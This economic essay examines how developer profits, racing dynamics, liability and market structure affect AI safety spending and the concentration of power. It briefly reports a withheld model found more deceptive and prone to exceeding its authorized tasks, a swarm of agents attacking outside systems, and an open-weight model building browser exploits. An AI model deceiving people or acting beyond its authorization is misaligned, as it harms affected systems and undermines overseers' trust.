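When a developer holds back chips and researchers from serving customers, it can use them for safety work instead of the next model. *Safety spending* here means the money, staff time and compute that a developer uses, and the delays it accepts, to keep its models from doing harm. How profits affect this spending depends partly on who would be harmed.

Customers pay for some safety work. A company won't keep using an agent that deletes its files or leaks its records, so a developer that prevents such failures can charge more or sell more, and competition encourages it to try. Other work, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, mainly protects people who aren't customers. Customers get the same product whether or not the developer runs the test. Guarding a model's weights protects both the public and the developer's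 profits, because it keeps a dangerous model from criminals as well as from rivals.

Investors look mainly at harm to the company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks markets reward more safety work than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

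### Two opposite claims about profit

There are two compatible claims about how profits affect safety. One is that low profits reduce spending on it, because a company struggling to survive cuts whatever its customers won't miss. The other is that large expected profits harm safety by making developers hurry.

Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $0.2 billion, plus the income from two months of its lead, and would lower the chance of an accident that ruins the company by one percentage point.

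| Developer | Future profits it could lose | Income from a month's lead | Gain from testing | Cost of testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin profits | $20 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | No |
| Large profits that last | $500 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $2.2 billion | Yes |
| Large profits that depend on being first | $500 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | $8.2 billion | No |

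A developer that expects lasting profits has a reason to protect them by testing, but one that must be first to profit has a reason to skip the test. These calculations leave out harm to outsiders. If the accident would also cost outsiders $1 trillion, lowering its probability by one percentage point would be worth another $10 billion, and testing would be worthwhile in all three cases.

### Racing to the Precipice

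*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the second claim. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

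A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

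s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less caution. A higher μ means more caution, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2. At this value, the range of capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

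| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it.

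More rivals don't always increase the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The model reveals little about how the size of profits affects safety, because it sets the winner's payoff at 1 however many rivals there are. Multiplying everyone's profit by ten would change nothing. The risk depends on how much better winning is than losing, relative to the winner's payoff. If the winner makes $100 billion, each loser makes $20 billion and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, then e is 0.8. With five teams that know nothing about capability and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 50%.

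- If competition halves everyone's profits, e is still 0.8 and the risk is still 50%.
- If it cuts the winner's profit to $25 billion and leaves the losers with $20 billion, e falls to 0.2 and the risk disappears.
- If it leaves the winner with $25 billion and the losers with nothing, e rises to 1 and the risk is 60%.

Lower profits would calm the race only if they narrowed the gap between the payoffs for finishing first and second. In late 2026 the loser of a round still had plenty of customers, which suggests e was well below 1 for the leading developers.

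The model also leaves out the financial cost of safety. Safety slows teams down in the model, but no team is ever too poor to be careful. There is also only one race, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and could lose all their later profits in an accident. Research on banks and airlines addresses both omissions.

### Banks with less to lose

A bank's *charter value* is the value its license to operate has because few others hold one. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had made American banks less careful by reducing that value. The government insured deposits, so insured depositors had little reason to avoid a reckless bank. It also charged every bank the same rate for this insurance, regardless of risk.

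To see why charter value matters, suppose a bank's owners have invested $100 million in it. Safe loans would earn them $50 million. Risky loans have an even chance of earning $300 million or losing $400 million, an average loss of $50 million. But the owners can lose only their $100 million, and the insurer pays the rest.

| Charter value | Owners' average gain from risky loans | From safe loans | Owners choose |
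|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $50 million | Risky loans |
| $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Either |
| $200 million | $0 | $50 million | Safe loans |

Keeley measured charter value by comparing the market value of large banking companies' assets with the value recorded in their accounts. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* describes growing competition from the 1960s as one cause of the fall in charter values in the 1970s and early 1980s. Keeley found that banks with higher charter values held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners had reason to worry about risk. He blamed the decline in charter values for much of the rise in bank failures. Later tests of the link between charter value and risk have had mixed results.

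Like the owners of these banks, the owners of AI developers have limited liability, so others bear any harm greater than the company's worth. At Anthropic's offering value of $1.5 trillion, an extra percentage point of risk that an accident destroys the company would cost its shareholders $15 billion, almost three months' revenue. By Keeley's reasoning, the prospect of that loss gives them a strong incentive to be careful.

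A cautious bank kept its charter, but an AI developer that delays a release out of caution may lose its lead and the profits that caution was supposed to protect. Keeley's result therefore applies best to a developer whose customers would stay through a delay, and much less to one whose customers switch to whichever model is best.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied the first claim directly. She compared accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

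A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice that size. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it hard to attribute the result to good managers improving both profits and safety.

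The estimated effect for the smaller airlines was two to three times the average, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have supervised them more closely.

A later study by Peter Madsen looked at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found instead that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where Madsen worked. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their target may have been tempted to save on safety to reach it, so safety doesn't always improve as profits rise.

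Rose's result probably carries over to AI safety work that customers reward, since passengers are the main victims of a crash and can choose another airline. It is weaker evidence about work that protects outsiders. Money also doesn't seem to limit the leading AI developers the way it limited small airlines. Anthropic had more than $130 billion of cash and short-term investments in September 2026, and it may have been more reluctant to accept a month of delay than to pay for a few hundred more safety researchers. The smaller developers that spend several times their revenue on research are more like Rose's small airlines.

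### What developers reveal about their spending

No leading developer publishes accounts that separate safety from other research. OpenAI's leaked accounts combine all research spending into one figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicizing AI's risks, but readers can't check this claim without a figure. METR might have supplied a figure for compute, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment.

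OpenAI made the clearest public promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI had no profits then, but it was raising billions of dollars, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain the broken promise.

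Developers keep their budgets secret, so the best evidence of their spending on safety is what they give up for it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

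OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue when it held back its flagship model, so a company evidently doesn't need profits to do this. But the decision may not have hurt its business much. GPT-6 Astra was still selling well, and its replacement came only weeks after the planned date. Business customers also don't want a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions. Another failure would have been especially embarrassing because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

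Some of Anthropic's positions have hurt its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to give the American military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In its S-1 filing, the company warns that the dispute could also put off other customers.

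Anthropic postponed training its next model to secure the weights and to allow time to improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay lasted at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. This wait mostly protects people other than Anthropic's customers, who gain little from it.

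### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced that commitment in February 2026 with nonbinding goals and regular risk reports, and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

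Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it. If having more to lose were enough to make a developer careful, the commitment should have become easier to keep. But by then the company's rivals were also stronger and its models were more capable.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly.

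Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as taking the same approach to slowing down, with the company giving outside evaluators access on its own but slowing its progress only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, perhaps to look like a normal company. The six-week delay, announced a month later, went further than his reading suggests.

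*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a pledge to slow down only if every rival verifiably does so "never has to be kept", because one rival never will. That is fair while nobody can verify or enforce such a pledge. But a developer that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, so the condition isn't necessarily an excuse.

None of these cases can isolate the effect of profit. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its value, its rivals, its models and the politics of AI had all changed since 2023. Anthropic is also unusual because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of other people it affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Developers also choose which sacrifices to announce. A better test would compare several developers' safety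 budgets before and after their profits changed for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a jump in chip rents, but nobody outside the companies has the data.

### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to protect outsiders, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion safety measure would remove the risk. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay for all the harm, so its expected liability is $5 billion and buying the measure would save it money. A developer worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so its expected liability is $200 million and it does better financially by skipping the measure.

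Liability therefore weakens as competition erodes profits. Requiring insurance could solve this, because an insurer that covered the whole risk would charge even the small developer about $5 billion. But the insurer would have to be able to pay, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would also have to prove which model caused the harm, and this could be difficult with open weights that anyone can modify.

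### Rules for everyone

A rule that applies to all developers lets each of them be careful without losing ground to the others. Without such a rule, a developer that tests for two extra months loses two months of its lead.

The airline industry's record suggests that an industry can have thin margins and still be safe if no company may cut safety below a minimum. The United States began deregulating fares and routes in 1978, but the FAA kept its safety rules. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk after deregulation, even though price competition became much fiercer. However, the FAA had decades of crashes from which to learn which precautions work, and AI regulators have much less experience to draw on.

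Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working within each company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier AI. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Such rules have fixed costs that favor large companies, and they don't bind developers in other countries.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An accord without penalties leaves each company with the same incentive to cut corners as before.

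### Agreements to slow down together

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In the earlier example of a research race, each developer would have kept three times as much profit if both had spent less, so such an agreement could increase their profits as well as their safety.

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and customers can't easily distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded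 favorably to the proposal.

An agreement also needs a way to catch cheating, which is one purpose of the embedded evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a developer might take more risks if it learned it was slightly behind, so the evaluators could report only whether each developer had kept its commitments, not how capable its unreleased models were. Chinese developers are a harder problem, because the best of them are only months behind and an agreement among American companies would give them time to catch up.

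### The Windfall Clause

A different proposal is meant to make winning less important. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a significant share of world output. In the race model, this promise could lower e, because a losing team would know that some of the winner's gains would go to everyone.

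Under an illustrative schedule, a developer would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits in the next bracket. World output is now about $125 trillion a year, so payments would begin once annual profits passed about $125 billion.

| Annual profit | Payment |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nothing |
| $120 billion | Nothing |
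| $500 billion | $3.75 billion |
| $2 trillion | About $161 billion |

The second row is the annual profit that Anthropic would need, without growth, to justify its $1.5 trillion valuation at an 8% return. Even a developer that earned this much might therefore owe nothing under the clause. If competition erodes developers' profits, they will have no windfall to share, although AI may still be creating great wealth for customers and chip owners who never signed the clause. The clause also provides no money for safety work before a windfall arrives, when developers are deciding how much testing they can afford.

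## Who gains power if profits erode, and if they do not

A promise like the Windfall Clause takes effect only when a developer earns enormous profits, but a developer can become powerful without them. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* describes a future in which world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045 and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, earning $10 trillion of revenue each. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, like those of American grocery stores, so each company makes $100 billion in profit a year. That is less than 0.02% of world output, too little to trigger the clause. Yet if one of the four shut down, $10 trillion of work a year would stop until customers found another supplier.

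A developer can be both very profitable and easy to replace. If its model is the best for six months, it may earn high margins and still lose its customers soon after a rival overtakes it.

### Three kinds of power

*Market power* is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost without losing most of its customers. *Control over compute* is the ability to decide who uses a large number of chips, and for what. *Political power* is the ability to shape laws and what governments and citizens can do.

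Market power, control of computing power, and political power can each exist without the others. The maker of the only program that dental laboratories can use has market power, but it has no data centers and little influence on the government. A university with a supercomputer decides which researchers may use it, but has nothing to sell. A legislature can ban an AI model without owning any chips. The American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 even though the company's revenue was growing fast, as Grogan describes.

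Profit and control can also belong to different people within one company. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, reports that Anthropic's share offering gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single share. If competition wiped out the company's profits, investors would lose most of what they paid for, but the founders could still outvote them.

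### Four outcomes

In an earlier example, an hour of AI work saved a customer $30 in wages and used $2 of compute. The table uses invented prices to show who would keep the remaining $28 in four possible markets.

| Outcome | Price | Customer keeps | Developer gets, before research costs | Chip owners get above their costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, plentiful chips | $2 | $28 | $0 | $0 |
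| Many suppliers, scarce chips | $20 | $10 | $0 | $18 |
| A few survivors | $8 | $22 | $6 | $0 |
| One developer far ahead | $25 | $5 | $23 | $0 |

Profits erode only if good models keep reaching many sellers, chips become plentiful and customers can leave. Customers then gain nearly all the value, and no developer can dictate terms to them. Companies that already have a lot of work to automate gain the most. Narayanan and Kapur point out that people fear an AI monopoly even though models are nearly interchangeable and easy to switch between. They expect the fear to become more realistic as developers sell products that are harder to leave than a model alone.

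If chip factories and power plants can't keep up with demand, developers compete just as hard, but the owners of chips, suitable land and electricity collect the income. These owners also choose whom to supply, which gives them power over every developer that has to rent from them. Governments gain some of that power too, because they can block chip exports or refuse to permit data centers.

In the third outcome, developers that can't cover their research costs merge, sell out or stop training frontier models, and the few that remain can raise prices. Their shareholders gain if the higher margins exceed the cost of research. Governments benefit from having fewer companies to supervise, but they also come to depend on those companies.

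One developer gets far ahead only if its research lead grows faster than rivals can learn from it. Korinek and Vipra expect control of AI that far ahead to bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" well beyond the economy. The developer might lose that power, since a government that felt threatened could try to take over the company.

### How a crowded market tips

Korinek and Vipra take seriously the possibility that only a few AI developers will survive, because digital platform markets developed that way in the early 2000s. Many companies entered each market and lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived. Most then gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits, a process economists call *tipping*.

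Four forces helped the platforms dominate their markets: average costs that fell with size, networks that became more useful as people joined, user data that improved the product, and users' habits. The network effect is weak in AI, since ChatGPT is not much more useful to one person because others have it. Costs probably matter most. In the earlier $50 billion market, three developers could each pay $5 billion for training, but only one could pay $20 billion. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training costs or revenue will grow faster. At OpenAI in 2025, revenue grew 3.5-fold and research spending 2.5-fold, so the market was not obviously becoming too small for several developers.

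Korinek and Vipra's other concern is *vertical integration*, in which a company joins with its suppliers or distributors. A cloud company that owned a developer could refuse chips to rival developers or favor its own model in its office software. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models, so it could have withheld compute from OpenAI. That danger has shrunk because OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

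Integration can also lower prices. Suppose compute costs $2, a cloud company adds 50%, and a developer adds another 50%. The customer pays $4.50. If the two companies merge and add 50% only once, the customer pays $3. Regulators therefore have to judge each case by whether rivals can still get chips and reach customers.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so these figures don't show who was using them.

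OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100s) | Likely range | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
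| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The total of 16 million assumes that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total is 12 million, and the five developers' combined share rises from 38% to about half. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook, Instagram and Google.

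The location of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. American law therefore applies to most of the world's AI compute, whoever rents it.

The figures for the end of 2025 are out of date. The compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, chips added this year make up around 60% of the total.

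The two largest independent developers are also growing faster than the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects them to control most usable compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Both projections hold only if the two companies keep finding the money and cloud owners keep renting out chips they could use themselves.

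### Signs of each outcome

| Outcome | What would point to it | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, plentiful chips | Chip rents fall to owners' costs, and rivals' prices converge | More than 130 inference providers on OpenRouter, but Nvidia's B200 rented for over five times its owner's cost |
| Many suppliers, scarce chips | Suppliers' margins stay high while developers' shrink | Operating margins of 59–80% at Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix, and a loss at Anthropic |
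| A few survivors | Developers merge or quit the frontier, and the remaining ones raise prices | SpaceX rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of its own AI division, but prices are falling |
| One developer far ahead | The gap in quality grows for several releases, and the leader raises prices or stops selling its best model | Signs of faster research at Anthropic, but the best open-weight model is about three months behind |

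The evidence fits the second outcome best. Chip owners and chipmakers could lose that income quickly if AI spending fell. SpaceX's change of business may be an early step toward the third outcome.

### If capital can do all the work

Income from owning chips is income from *capital*, meaning everything productive besides labor. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens when machines can replace people in all production.

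They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. If a country doubles its machines without adding workers, the return on each machine might fall by 60%, so total capital income falls by 20% while wages rise. If robots can operate the new machines, the return might fall by only 20%, so capital income rises by 60%. If investors keep adding capital under those conditions, capital's share of all income approaches 100%.

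Capital is much less evenly spread than income. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Small investors can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

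The owners of chips, robots and factories could receive nearly all of the world's income even if competition wiped out AI developers' profits. Trammell and Patel note that the owners of things that complement a new technology usually get most of the gains from it, as businesses that used the railroads did.

One proposal is a high, progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide because owners could otherwise move new investment to a country with lower taxes. Its proponents also favor heavy taxes on large inheritances. They expect taxes on land and other natural resources to raise too little, since these earn only about 5% of world income.

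Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal but doubts that it will reach 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, the share can reach 100% only if another machine is always worth buying, however many already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always earn more than 33% a year for accumulation to continue. Otherwise it stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

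His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. With a 20% tax, an investment must earn 6.25% before tax, so investors stop building anything that earns less. Workers then have fewer machines and lower wages. Owners could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but still think it worthwhile. Albrecht's objection matters most during the transition, while many people still live on wages. If labor's share of income were close to zero, there would be few wages for the tax to reduce.

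Other critics question whether today's shareholders would keep their property. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume both that AI can do everything and that property laws will stay stable. A commenter under Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up owning the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people do. The essay's conclusions about taxes depend on governments still being able to collect them.

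### What open weights spread

Open weights let an organization use a model without the developer's permission. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer's access during a dispute, which it couldn't do if the customer had downloaded the weights. Open weights also protect customers of closed models from high prices, because a developer that raises its price too far will lose business to the free model.

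The same file can give criminals a dangerous ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model found the flaws by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so defenders have little time to prepare once a closed model gains a dangerous skill.

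Open weights do much less to spread control over compute. In the earlier cost example, replacing an hour of human work took 0.14 of an H100-hour. At that rate, ten AI workers need one or two chips, which a small company can rent. A million working at once need about 140,000 chips, which would cost $3.7 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour. Few organizations can run that many copies, even though anyone may make them.

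Open weights give more people access to uses that need little compute, including ordinary office work and some kinds of hacking. They weaken developers' market power but leave large-scale production to whoever has the chips. The case for releasing a model is therefore strong if people with little compute can do only mild harm with it, but weak if a few thousand dollars of compute could cause a disaster. Korinek and Vipra warn that open release may stop being feasible if models become dangerous enough, even though it helps competition.

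### Remedies for each outcome

In a market with many suppliers and plentiful chips, governments mainly need to keep it easy for customers to switch suppliers. *Portability* rules would let a customer take its records and an agent's accumulated memory to a competitor. *Interoperability* rules would require models to work through common formats such as the Model Context Protocol.

The remedies for scarce chips are more supply, through steps such as faster approval of power plants, and rules that stop cloud companies from refusing chips to their rivals. Governments could also provide *public compute*, meaning chips they own or rent for researchers and small companies. At the July cost of $1.17 per chip per hour, 100,000 H100s would cost about $1 billion a year. Those chips would help universities a great deal, but they would equal only 0.6% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

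*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* doubts that a state-funded competitor would do well in a market where private companies already spend so much on chips and engineers. It favors a public laboratory only for a goal the market neglects. It also argues for leaving the market structure alone for now, because a temporary lead rewards innovation and competitors soon catch up. That advice suits a market where competitors are close behind the leader, but it would be risky if they were running out of money.

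Merger control is the natural remedy when the number of developers is shrinking, but some takeovers don't look like mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff and paid the startup $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to examine such deals and to have stronger powers to block acquisitions before they happen, because companies can't take back secrets they have shared. Other regulation can also come too late. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before the strictest duties apply, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

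Merger control does nothing about a developer that got far ahead through its own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest that such a company might have to serve similar customers on equal terms, as a public utility does. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and a similar head start with a far better model could decide which companies win in other industries. Korinek and Vipra also consider requiring leaders to share research, but this would spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Governments would also need to limit the developer's political power, since fair prices would not stop it from using its best model to influence elections.

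### Why taxing developers' profits would raise little

A tax on profits raises money only from profitable companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A tax on Anthropic's profits does not apply to that spending, because the company deducts it as a cost. The table shows how much an extra 20% tax on operating profit would have raised in that quarter if the companies had changed nothing in response.

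| Company | Home | Operating profit | Revenue from a 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | −$0.6 billion | $0 |
| OpenAI | United States | −$10.9 billion | $0 |
| Nvidia | United States | $77.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| SK hynix | South Korea | $62.8 billion | $12.6 billion |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $27.4 billion | $5.5 billion |

More than half of the revenue would come from companies outside the United States. An American government that wanted to share AI's gains with its citizens could tax Nvidia, but it would need agreements with South Korea and Taiwan to tax much of the rest.

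A tax on scarcity rent also has to treat chips differently from land, because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land but may lead chipmakers to build fewer factories, which would prolong the shortage. Governments could reduce that problem by letting companies deduct the full cost of a new factory in the year they build it, so that the tax falls mainly on income above a normal return.

A tax on shareholders' wealth would raise money even if the company made no profit. At Anthropic's offering price, a 1% yearly tax on the value of its shares would raise $15 billion. But that value depends on the profits investors expect, so the tax would raise less as soon as they decided that competition would keep profits low. If one developer pulled far ahead instead, its income would appear in its accounts, and an ordinary profits tax would work much better.
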